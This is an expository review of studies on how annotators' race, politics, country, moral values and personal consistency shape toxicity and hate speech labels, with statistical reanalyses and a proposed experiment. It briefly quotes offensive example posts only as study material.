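For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 US crowdworkers how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs or swearing, such as "Where is white history month?" Five were everyday messages in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearing about harmless subjects, such as mosquito bites. The annotators received no definitions, and after rating the posts they filled in questionnaires about their beliefs.

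The table shows how some of these beliefs correlated with the offensiveness ratings. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. A dash means there was no significant relationship.

| Annotator's outlook | Anti-Black posts | African American English posts | Vulgar posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – | – |
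| Hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Offensive speech should be free | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | – | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |

Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white annotators gave them 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one about 58% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. These results fit poorly with the claim, which Cercas Curry and colleagues repeat, that white annotators are much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Ratings in this pool differed far more by annotators' beliefs than by their race, and the racial gap in offensiveness ratings is equivalent to a correlation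 of only about 0.10.

The correlation for racist beliefs partly measures whether annotators agree with what the posts say. The questionnaire measures resentment towards racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists, and some of the posts express much the same views. In one, the author complains of not getting government benefits "just for being white". An annotator who shares that complaint will score high on the questionnaire and will also see little wrong with the post. The correlation might be weaker for a kind of racism that few annotators would endorse.

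Conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberal annotators did, and the vulgar posts as more offensive. One problem for the standpoint view is that a group with higher ratings may just have a lower threshold for taking offense in general. That cannot explain these ratings, because the gap changes direction with the kind of post. The two groups could still have different thresholds for racism and for swearing, but they would then differ in what they object to as well as in how readily they object.

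Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate African American English as more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference. Annotators with racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist, with a correlation of 0.09. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the effect was larger for posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word. The first study excluded swearing and slurs from its dialect posts, but the second allowed them, so annotators in the second may have been reacting to particular words more than to the dialect.

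### Recruiting annotators by identity

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, had three pools of US annotators label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and members of the control pool were neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest were a neutral sample. Five people from each pool rated each comment.

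The next table shows the control pool's odds of applying a label divided by the odds in each of the other pools. A ratio below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control compared with African American pool | Control compared with LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.99 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| Identity attack | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Insult | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Profanity | 0.95 | 0.96 |
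| Threat | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Most of these gaps are tiny and reach statistical significance because of the large number of ratings (382,500). If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, a ratio of 0.96 would put the control pool at about 19%. The relative gap for threats is larger, but threats are rare. If African American annotators saw a threat in 2% of comments, the control pool would see one in about 1.4%.

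The average differences between the pools are small partly because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. One comment said sarcastically that someone was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist. All five control annotators rated it toxic, and none of the five African American annotators did. Perhaps the control annotators reacted to the racial wording and the African American annotators recognised a complaint about prejudice. The pools disagreed in the opposite direction about a comment that stressed that a killer was black and the victims white. For about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool.

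Chance could account for much of that 12%. If individual ratings of a comment typically vary by about a point (one standard deviation), two pools of five drawn from the same population would differ by at least a full point on more than a tenth of comments. Chance could also explain the striking examples, which Goyal and colleagues picked from the most disputed of 25,500 comments. When every annotator is equally likely to call a comment toxic or not toxic, all five in one pool will call it toxic and all five in the other will call it not toxic about once in 500 times. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect by chance.

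The content of the disputed comments is better evidence that annotators' identity matters. Of the comments with large gaps between pools, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50% of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly. This difference could also arise because comments about identity are harder for everyone to judge and so produce more gaps by chance.

How annotators were selected also affects what the small ratios mean. Candidates took a 50-question test on toxicity, saw an explanation for each wrong answer, and had to match at least 75% of the set answers. A recruitment company then chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about African Americans and LGBTQ people out of the test to avoid dictating the answers they were studying. But a candidate who considered harsh political insults normal debate could still fail, whichever group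 they were recruited for. The test therefore selected people in each group who already shared the researchers' general idea of toxicity, and the explanations brought them closer to it.

Without the screening test, the pools might have differed more, or they might have differed less, because careless annotators answer at random, which makes any real gap look smaller. The published ratios apply to screened annotators aged 18 to 35. Measuring the effect of the screening would require an unscreened pool to rate the same comments.

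### Missed harm and amplified harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders overlook harm, as people who favour recruiting in-group annotators often assume. The study used 828 US annotators and covered eight groups that are often abused. Three members of the targeted group and three other people rated each post. The posts were 2,520 machine-generated statements from an earlier dataset, plus 4,302 versions in which a language model had added a comment before and after the statement.

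Suvarna and colleagues call a post a "missed harm" if only the in-group considers it toxic, and an "amplified harm" if only the out-group does. The mosque comment would be a missed harm if only the Muslim annotators called it toxic.

Members of the group a post was about and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders more often amplified harm (rated a post as more toxic than group members did) than missed it (rated it as less toxic). They rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Missed and amplified harm were roughly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

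With three annotators on each side, much of the 27.5% could again be due to chance. If 30% of people in both groups consider a post toxic, the majority votes of three random people from each group would differ about a third of the time. But chance would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often, so it does not explain why the results lean one way for Asian people and the other way for women. This pattern is stronger evidence of a group difference than the 27.5% is.

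The result also shows that outsiders do not always under-report harm. A dataset creator who replaced out-group annotators with in-group ones would get more "toxic" labels for posts about Asian people and fewer for posts about women. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some groups and now overestimate the harm to them. The wording of the study's question may also have contributed. Annotators were asked whether a post would be toxic to the target group, so outsiders had to predict other people's reactions, and a cautious person who is unsure may assume offence.

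The question's wording also matters for their conclusion that in-group labels should be the gold standard. If the question is whether a post would be toxic to women, women's answers are close to true by definition. Their answers are less authoritative on whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and labels alone cannot show who would be right about that.

The size of the gap between insiders and outsiders evidently depends on how much of the conversation annotators can see. Adding comments reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, and more harm was missed on average. Posts about Muslims, women and Black people tended to become toxic in context, while posts about the other groups tended to become harmless. A language model wrote the added comments, so real conversations might have different effects.

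### Disagreement among insiders

Three women cannot represent all women if women disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* predicted and found low agreement within communities about reclaimed slurs. Its annotators were Black people, LGBTQ people and women, recruited through professional networks such as Queer in AI. For each of three slurs, six to nine members of the relevant community judged 100 posts. They decided whether the slur was derogatory, whether they would want the post reported as hate speech if its author belonged to their community, and whether they would want it reported if the author did not.

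Krippendorff's alpha was at most 0.33 for every question about every slur, far below the customary threshold of 0.80. Agreement was highest on whether the slur was derogatory, with an alpha of 0.19 for the n-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.33 for the b-word. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 on whether to report a post by a fellow member of the community.

The lowest alpha on reporting, −0.06, came from Black annotators considering posts by outsiders who used the n-word. They may still have mostly agreed, because when nearly everyone gives the same answer, the disagreement expected by chance is so small that a few dissenting votes can push alpha to zero.

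Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge, which people can have even when they share an identity. One person took a joke about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, who has an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. Annotators also saw posts that used the f-word to mean a cigarette, as in British slang, and the b-word to mean a dog. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that upbringing and personal history also contributed to different judgements.

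The annotators were not a representative sample, and the paper does not claim they were. They all belonged to AI research circles, so they had more in common with each other than most members of their communities do, but they still disagreed. The study cannot show whether insiders agree with each other less than outsiders would, because no outsiders rated the posts.

### Safety ratings with more than a hundred raters

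Larger panels make results less dependent on chance. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 US raters each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and a person trying to provoke it. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor-quality work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation, from 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial people. Raters answered 16 questions on topics including harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" was enough to label a conversation unsafe.

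*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference. That is plausible, but with groups of this size, a gap this large would occur by chance in a few per cent of conversations, and there were 350 to choose from.

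A better test uses all the conversations together, but ratings from the same person are not independent. An unusually strict rater adds 350 strict ratings to their group's total, so two or three such people can make a group of 23 look strict. Homan and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, a regression that gives each annotator and each item its own baseline, so that group effects are not confused with individual ones. They combined the 350 conversations with another 990 judged by raters in India and the United States.

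They found that demographic traits affected ratings in combination. For instance, ethnicity and gender had a strong joint effect among South Asian and East Asian women, which would not show up in separate comparisons by gender and by ethnicity. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded particularly strongly to more harmful conversations, but only ten raters were Indigenous, so that result is weak evidence about Indigenous people in general.

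Raters also differed from the safety specialists who write the guidelines for such work. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert's label on 34% of the 350 conversations. Experts alone called 30% of the conversations unsafe, and the crowd alone called 4% unsafe. A diverse crowd may overlook many problems, or the experts may be overcautious because the guidelines are stricter than the public wants. A chatbot developer's choice between experts and crowdworkers could change about a third of the labels in a set like this one.

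### Five countries that use English

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, built the CREHate dataset to compare hate speech labels from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They took 980 posts from an existing, mostly American dataset and collected 600 more from the other four countries, using search terms that local people suggested. Five annotators in each country labelled every post as hate or not hate, after reading a definition and examples.

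The majority labels of all five countries matched on 56.2% of posts. Australia and the UK agreed most often, on 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. Agreement was lower on the locally collected posts than on the mostly American ones.

One Australian post used a slur for Aboriginal people to say that only "real" ones get special treatment. Most annotators in Australia, the UK and South Africa labelled it hate, while most in Singapore and the United States did not. Lee and colleagues present it as a post that requires knowledge of a particular minority. An annotator who doesn't know the word cannot tell that it is a slur, so the post reads to them like a complaint about an unspecified group.

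Unlike most researchers in this area, Lee and colleagues checked how much disagreement to expect by chance. They repeatedly drew two groups of five from each post's 25 annotations, ignoring country, and compared the groups' majority labels. These random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8%, so grouping annotators by country raised disagreement by about two percentage points.

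Lee and colleagues rightly stress how unlikely such a result is by chance, but most of the disagreement between countries would have occurred without any national difference. The exception is Singapore and South Africa, whose 26% disagreement is clearly above the level for random groups. Australia and the UK disagreed less than random groups did.

Singapore's labels may seem distinctive partly because its annotators were less consistent. Alpha was 0.34 among annotators in Singapore and 0.35 in South Africa, the lowest of the five countries, compared with 0.46 in the United States. When annotators in a country agree less, its majority labels are less stable, and two unstable sets of labels will differ more often even if both populations have the same views. The random groups do not correct for this because they mix annotators from all five countries.

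To explain the differences, two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. Sarcasm was the most common specific reason, followed by personal bias on divisive subjects. The researchers inferred these reasons from the posts and did not ask the annotators for theirs. They first judged the posts independently, with only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.56), then discussed them and settled on joint answers.

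### Twenty-one countries

The widest comparison is *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), in which 4,309 annotators in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, rated the offensiveness of 4,554 English comments. Each person rated 40 comments, and at least three people from each region rated every comment. The researchers chose half the comments because they were likely to divide opinion, and most of the rest because they mentioned a gender, sexual or religious group.

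The spread of ratings varied by country, and China, Brazil and Egypt stood out. Regions disagreed more over comments about social groups than over other comments, even though the researchers had picked many of the latter for being contentious. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues found that disputed comments mention identity more often.

Davani and colleagues also measured whether people agree more with others from their own region than with people elsewhere, using scores on the same scale as alpha. In North America, agreement was 0.14 within the region and 0.11 with other regions. In Sub-Saharan Africa, the figures were 0.14 and 0.10, and in the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) both were 0.09. North Americans therefore agreed slightly more with each other than with people elsewhere, but even their agreement with each other was barely above chance. Agreement was low partly because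 of the choice of comments, since easier ones would have produced more agreement everywhere.

For some comments, the majority label depended on the region. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the region containing India and Singapore did not. This split puts Egypt with Canada and Germany with Ghana, which matches no obvious cultural divide. It could easily be due to chance, since there were as few as three annotators per region and Davani and colleagues present the comment as one of those with the highest disagreement across regions.

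Like Goyal and colleagues, they used a test to remove unreliable annotators. They excluded anyone who gave a different rating to even one of five comments that the researchers unanimously considered "not offensive at all". The filter was light because the comments were mild, such as "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on." But an attentive person who found that comment slightly dismissive would still have failed. If such readings are more common in some countries than in others, the filter narrowed the differences between countries that it was meant to protect.

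### Country, language and culture

An annotator's country and the language they read are distinct from their culture, the norms and knowledge they share with other people. Researchers usually record country and draw conclusions about culture. For example, CREHate treats Singapore as a single culture, although Lee and colleagues point out that it has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities whose labels might differ. D3CODE groups Singapore with India in an "Indian Cultural Sphere", so a Chinese Singaporean would represent Singapore in one dataset and the Indian Cultural Sphere in the other. Davani and colleagues acknowledge that no country is culturally uniform and that they did not collect locally important categories such as caste.

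Both datasets use only English, so differences between groups can't come from translation, but they could come from fluency. English is an official language in Singapore and South Africa but not everyone's first language, and D3CODE relied on annotators' own reports that they read it well. Its participants could answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose this for about 6% of comments, compared with 2% to 4% in the other regions. If poor English were the main reason for choosing it, people in the regions where English is most widely spoken should have chosen it less. Perhaps second-language readers guessed rather than admit confusion, in which case their guesses would look like cultural differences.

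When each community annotates comments in its own language, differences between the comments can be mistaken for differences between the annotators. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, had native speakers label Reddit comments in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch, and found that apparent disagreements often came from different but defensible readings of a comment. But the comments were not the same in every language, so a higher rate of toxic labels in Turkish than in Dutch could reflect the comments as much as the annotators. Translating one set of comments would not fully solve this, because a translated insult may be harsher or milder than the original. Bilingual annotators could rate the same comments in both languages, so that at least the annotator stays the same.

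Differences between recruitment platforms can also be mistaken for cultural differences. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* that safety judgements of chatbot conversations differed significantly between annotation platforms as well as between regions. CREHate recruited its Australian, British and South African annotators through Prolific, its Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and its Singaporeans through Tictag. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from those of other countries, but because only Singapore used Tictag, the difference could come from culture, the platform or both. The platform does not always matter much, since American and British labels agreed more often than those of random groups despite coming from different platforms. To separate the two effects in Singapore, researchers would need to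 recruit annotators there through two platforms.

### What would show a cause

All these comparisons show that labels correlate with a trait, but they can't establish whether the trait or something associated with it caused the difference, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be Black, conservative or Singaporean. Balancing the groups helps rule out other explanations, but only those researchers think of. DICES aimed for similar numbers of raters in each combination of age and ethnicity, so a difference between its Black and White raters is less likely to be due to age. It could still be due to income, or to who signs up for this kind of work.

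In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the same annotators judged each post twice, each time with a different assumption about its author. For the n-word and the f-word, they were generally less inclined to report a post when they supposed that its author belonged to their own community. The assumed author must have made the difference, because the annotator and the post stayed the same. The size of the effect is less certain, because annotators who see both questions side by side may feel that they are expected to give different answers. Showing each version to a different half of the annotators would avoid that.

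The same approach could test the explanation for the Australian post. Researchers could show the post to new annotators in Singapore and the United States and tell a random half of them what the slur means. If only the informed half called the post hate, missing knowledge would be the cause, and a note in the guidelines could fix it. If both halves called it harmless, the annotators would differ from Australians in what they count as hate, and such a note would not change their labels.

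## Whether identity, belief or the individual explains the difference

Dataset creators who recruit one woman to supply "the female perspective" commit the ecological fallacy, because they expect one person to judge as the group does on average. The racial gap that Sap and colleagues measured was too small to infer any one annotator's judgments from their race.

### What group membership adds

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing an annotator's group helps a model predict their labels when it has already been trained on some of them. They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 US annotators, about 22 labels each. Their basic model has a shared part that processes every comment and a separate layer for each annotator, which learns from that person's labels. In a second version, annotators of the same gender also share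 a layer. In a third, they kept these shared layers but assigned annotators to them at random. They repeated the test with age, education and sexual orientation.

The real-group version did no better than the random-group version. The researchers scored each version with F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight. On women's labels, the basic version scored 62.2 out of 100, the real-group version 62.3 and the random-group version 62.4. On men's labels, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences between versions was statistically significant for any group.

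This result is narrow because the model trained on about 17 labels from each annotator, and those labels already reflected any influence of identity. If an annotator called 15 of 17 comments toxic, knowing that she is a woman does little to improve predictions of her other labels. It might help more with annotators whose labels the model has never seen. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect groups to matter more when the comments are about those groups, but this dataset's creators did not choose comments on that basis.

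### Counting people instead of ratings

Many studies that report group differences have a statistical problem, which an invented example can show. Five annotators from group A and five from group B each rate the same 50 posts for offensiveness. The annotators' average ratings in group A are 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. In group B they are 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4 and 2.6, so group B's overall average is 0.2 points higher.

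Chance might have produced that gap. An estimate's standard error is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, and as a rule of thumb, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of one point. A regression without annotator baselines treats the 250 ratings in each group as independent, so the gap's standard error is √(1/250 + 1/250), or about 0.09. The gap is more than twice that, so it looks significant.

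But there are only ten people. Within each group, the personal averages have a variance of 0.1, so the standard error is really √(0.1/5 + 0.1/5), or 0.2. The gap is only one standard error, a difference that often arises by chance. Replacing the most lenient member of group A with someone whose average is 2.6 would remove it. Having the same ten people rate thousands more posts would barely help, because the uncertainty comes mostly from who happened to be in each group.

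A multilevel model, with its baseline for each annotator, usually estimates about the same gap but no longer exaggerates how certain it is.

### POPQUORN and its reanalysis

*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset covering four language tasks. For one task, 262 people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5, about 50 comments each. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and race. Black annotators gave higher ratings than other racial groups, as did people over 60 compared with middle-aged people. Men and women did not differ significantly. The regression included a baseline for each comment but not for each annotator.

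In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) ran the regression both with and without annotator baselines. The table shows some of the differences that were significant without the baselines.

| Comparison | Gap without baselines (standard error) | Gap with baselines (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | 0.18 (0.04) | 0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino and Asian annotators | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |
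| White and Asian annotators | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) |
| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) |

The gaps between demographic groups hardly changed, but their standard errors grew about 3.6-fold and none remained significant. For comparing groups, 50 ratings from one person gave about as much information as four ratings from four different people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that age and occupation predict these same offensiveness ratings. It used ridge regression, which shrinks unstable estimates but does not by itself give each annotator a separate baseline, so it only weakly supports the original finding.

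Maurer and colleagues' main analysis also included 113 features of the comments' language and many interactions, for a total of 455 effects. In an interaction, the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, age might matter more for some comments than for others. With so many effects, some will look large by chance, so the researchers used a method that shrinks weak or uncertain estimates almost to zero. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% interval still excluded zero.

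Seven effects remained in POPQUORN, and none was an annotator trait on its own. Five were features of the language, such as the amount of negative wording. The other two were interactions between language and annotator traits. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and the effect of the number of people's names in a comment varied with the annotator's gender.

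### Three more datasets

Maurer and colleagues also analysed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with 1,385 annotators. Again, no annotator trait predicted the ratings on its own, but a combination of age and political ideology did. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Analysing age alone could average out these opposite patterns and make age seem irrelevant.

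Another surviving interaction in that corpus probably arose by chance from the way comments were assigned to annotators. Comments with a lot of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters went to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. With a different assignment, the apparent effect of religion might have disappeared.

The researchers split the annotators of the 21-country D3CODE dataset into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Care, a moral concern for protecting others from emotional and physical harm, was the one trait that survived on its own in both halves. About 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between annotator traits and particular kinds of words. For example, women tended to give higher ratings to comments containing slurs about prostitution. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves, so a new sample of similar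 people would probably produce a partly different set of effects.

The fourth dataset was the large toxicity corpus from which Orlikowski and colleagues drew their sample, and Maurer and colleagues analysed three random subsets of it. Two annotator characteristics remained predictive in all three: whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. These explain little, because wanting a comment removed is almost the same as calling it toxic. Questions about belief can predict labels better when they closely resemble the labelling question, but they then explain less about why annotators differ.

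### How much variance belongs to annotators

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* that demographic factors account for about 8% of the variance in sexism labels, but their figures do not support this. They analysed English and Spanish tweets, each labelled by six people, using a model with baselines for tweets, annotators and languages. Because the labels were "yes" or "no", they used logistic regression, in which the residual variance is fixed at π²/3 (about 3.29) rather than estimated from the data.

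| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Annotator | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Residual (fixed by the model) | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The first three shares add up to 92.3%, the figure Mohammadi and colleagues report. The "8%" is therefore the residual, which would be 3.29 whether or not demographics mattered. To calculate the demographic share, we would need to know how much the model's predictions vary with annotators' demographics alone.

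The large share for tweets mostly reflects annotators' agreement that some tweets are plainly sexist and others plainly are not, so it does not show that annotators hardly matter. When several people label the same tweet, only the annotator and residual variances, which total 8.83, can make their labels differ. Annotator baselines make up 5.54 of that total, or 63%. They measure how readily each person calls anything sexist, after the model has accounted for gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. Most of the disagreement therefore came from stable differences between people that these demographics did not explain.

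Some demographic differences remained significant. Annotators whose education ended with high school had 0.63 times the odds of labelling a tweet sexist compared with those who had a bachelor's degree. Annotators living in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. This second figure is hard to interpret because, in the same model, Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators. Together, the two estimates give a Black annotator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe. If most of the annotators in Africa were Black, the data contained little information for separating the effects of race and region.

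### Moral values and region

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, used the D3CODE ratings to investigate what lies behind personal differences. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. After rating the comments, participants completed a questionnaire on six moral concerns. Two of these, Care and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped to explain regional differences.

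Annotators who scored one point above their country's average on Care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, and the increase for Purity was 0.05 points. Xu and Jurgens cite this study as evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. However, the 39.5% covers everything that makes one annotator rate differently from another. That figure implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points in annotators' baselines, so a difference of 0.14 leaves most of the variation unexplained. General moral values appear to predict ratings much less well than beliefs about the subject of the posts, such as the racial attitudes that Sap and colleagues measured.

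The evidence on countries' shared values is inconclusive. A one-point difference between countries' average Care scores was associated with a rating difference of 0.27 points, nearly twice the figure for individuals, but the country-level association was not statistically significant. With only 21 countries, even a substantial effect could fail to reach significance.

Region may also affect ratings through belief. For instance, people in some regions may care more about protecting others and therefore rate comments as more offensive. Davani and colleagues found a significant but small indirect effect, of 0.034 points for Care and 0.007 for Purity. Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in the least sensitive regions to 1.19 in the most sensitive, so most of the regional difference must have other causes, which could include other beliefs. The order of the tasks is another weakness, because rating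 dozens of comments first may have influenced people's answers to the questions about morality.

The study also provides some evidence on the definition view. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in this group but remained significant.

### Gender outside toxicity

Pei and Jurgens found no significant difference between men's and women's offensiveness ratings, and Mohammadi and colleagues found none in sexism labels. Biester, Sharma and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), looked for gender differences in four tasks that have less to do with identity. Annotators judged the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of texts, and whether a writer was committed to a claim. The researchers repeatedly split the annotators into two random groups and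 compared them to see how large a gap chance could produce.

Biester and colleagues ran 11 tests of how men and women used the rating scales, and only one was significant. In that test, from the sentiment task, men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women, who more often chose neutral or extreme ratings. The researchers decided what to test in this task after looking at charts of the results, which makes a false positive more likely. They found no significant difference in the word similarity task, although they had expected one because many of the word pairs came from associations typical of men, women, Americans or Indians.

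The emotion result is less informative because the dataset had only three men and three women. Men seemed to give more ratings near zero, but one or two unusual people could have produced that pattern. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the test could hardly have shown a convincing difference even if one existed. Biester and colleagues warn against applying their results to hate speech, where a comment may target the annotator's own group.

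### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Identity and belief cannot explain why the same person labels the same text differently two weeks later. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 US crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks twice, two weeks apart. On average, annotators gave the same answer 74.2% of the time, and even the most consistent person did so only 81.5% of the time.

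For offensive language, annotators agreed with their own earlier labels 74.4% of the time and with one another 68.3% of the time. An annotator's earlier label therefore predicted their later one only slightly better than another person's label did. With two possible labels, annotators would be this inconsistent if they had a settled opinion on each text but randomly gave the opposite label about 15% of the time in each round.

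The researchers chose texts because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so people are probably more consistent on ordinary material. Sixteen people is also a small sample, although an earlier study of hate speech labels found almost the same rate, 74.5%. Whatever the exact rate, inconsistency limits how well any trait can predict a label.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that repeated labels would also separate differences in perspective, which should be stable, from ambiguity and carelessness, which should make labels inconsistent. To check this, two researchers independently classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, then resolved their disagreements with a third. The classifications did not match how consistently annotators had labelled the texts. The two researchers had also often disagreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26 for the offensive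 texts. Repeated labels can still measure instability, but it is unclear whether they can identify its cause.

### Real differences that an analysis can miss

Annotator baselines do not always eliminate demographic effects. Homan and colleagues included them in their study of chatbot safety, in which 60 to 104 people rated each conversation, and still found strong combined effects of ethnicity and gender. The number of raters in each group is important here. If personal averages have a standard deviation of half a point, as they roughly do in POPQUORN, researchers need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 points:

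people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 98

A sample of 262 people that mirrors the US population has only about 35 Black and 15 Asian members. It works well for estimating a national average but poorly for comparing minorities.

The choice of comparison group can also hide a difference. The POPQUORN table compares each racial group with Asian annotators, who were few. Black annotators' ratings were 0.19 points above theirs and white annotators' ratings were 0.10 points below, so the gap between Black and white annotators was 0.29 points. This gap is easier to estimate because there were far more white annotators than Asian ones. Assuming ten white annotators for every Asian one, the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.10 for the gap, which would make it significant even with annotator baselines. Maurer and colleagues did use white annotators as the comparison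 group in their main analysis, but they estimated 455 effects at once and shrank the uncertain ones, an approach they describe as conservative. The reanalysis shows that Pei and Jurgens overstated their certainty, but it is weak evidence that race made no difference.

Identity can have a tiny average effect on votes and still decide the labels that matter most to a group. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, of which 200 are about Muslims. Muslim annotators vote "toxic" 70% of the time on those 200 posts and other annotators 30% of the time, but the two groups vote alike on the remaining 9,800. Over the whole dataset, the groups' rates of voting "toxic" differ by 0.8 percentage points. If half the annotators are Muslim and half of all votes are "toxic", religion explains about 0.3% of the variance in votes, even in an analysis that allows its effect to depend on the topic.

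Now suppose that five annotators label each post and the majority decides the label. If all five are non-Muslims, about 33 of the 200 posts about Muslims will be labelled "toxic". If all five are Muslims, about 167 will. The choice of annotators changes the result for most of these posts, but for little more than 1% of the whole dataset. The gap in this example is larger than most that researchers have measured, but a smaller one would have the same kind of effect.

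### A study that could separate the explanations

To separate the effects of identity and belief on judgements of posts about race, researchers could recruit 100 Black and 100 white annotators who score high on a questionnaire about racial resentment, and 100 of each who score low. The annotators would answer the questionnaire several weeks before seeing any posts, so that the posts could not influence their answers. They would then all rate the same 60 posts, half of them about race, and rate them again a month later.

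If belief explains the labels, Black and white annotators with similar belief scores should rate the posts about race alike. If standpoint matters apart from belief, their ratings should still differ, mainly on those posts. If individual differences dominate, people in the same group with the same beliefs should still disagree widely, and each should give the same ratings again a month later. If carelessness is the main cause, each person's ratings should change over that month. Giving a random half of the annotators detailed guidelines would also test the definition view, though it would leave fewer people for each comparison.

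The study would need 48,000 ratings, slightly more than the 45,000 annotations in POPQUORN. At POPQUORN's pay of $12 an hour and its typical pace of 50 comments in 13 minutes, the ratings would cost about $2,500. Finding the annotators would probably be harder than paying them, because some combinations of group and belief are likely to be rare. The study also wouldn't show where the beliefs came from. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years and see whether experiences such as being a target of racism came before changes in their beliefs and labels.

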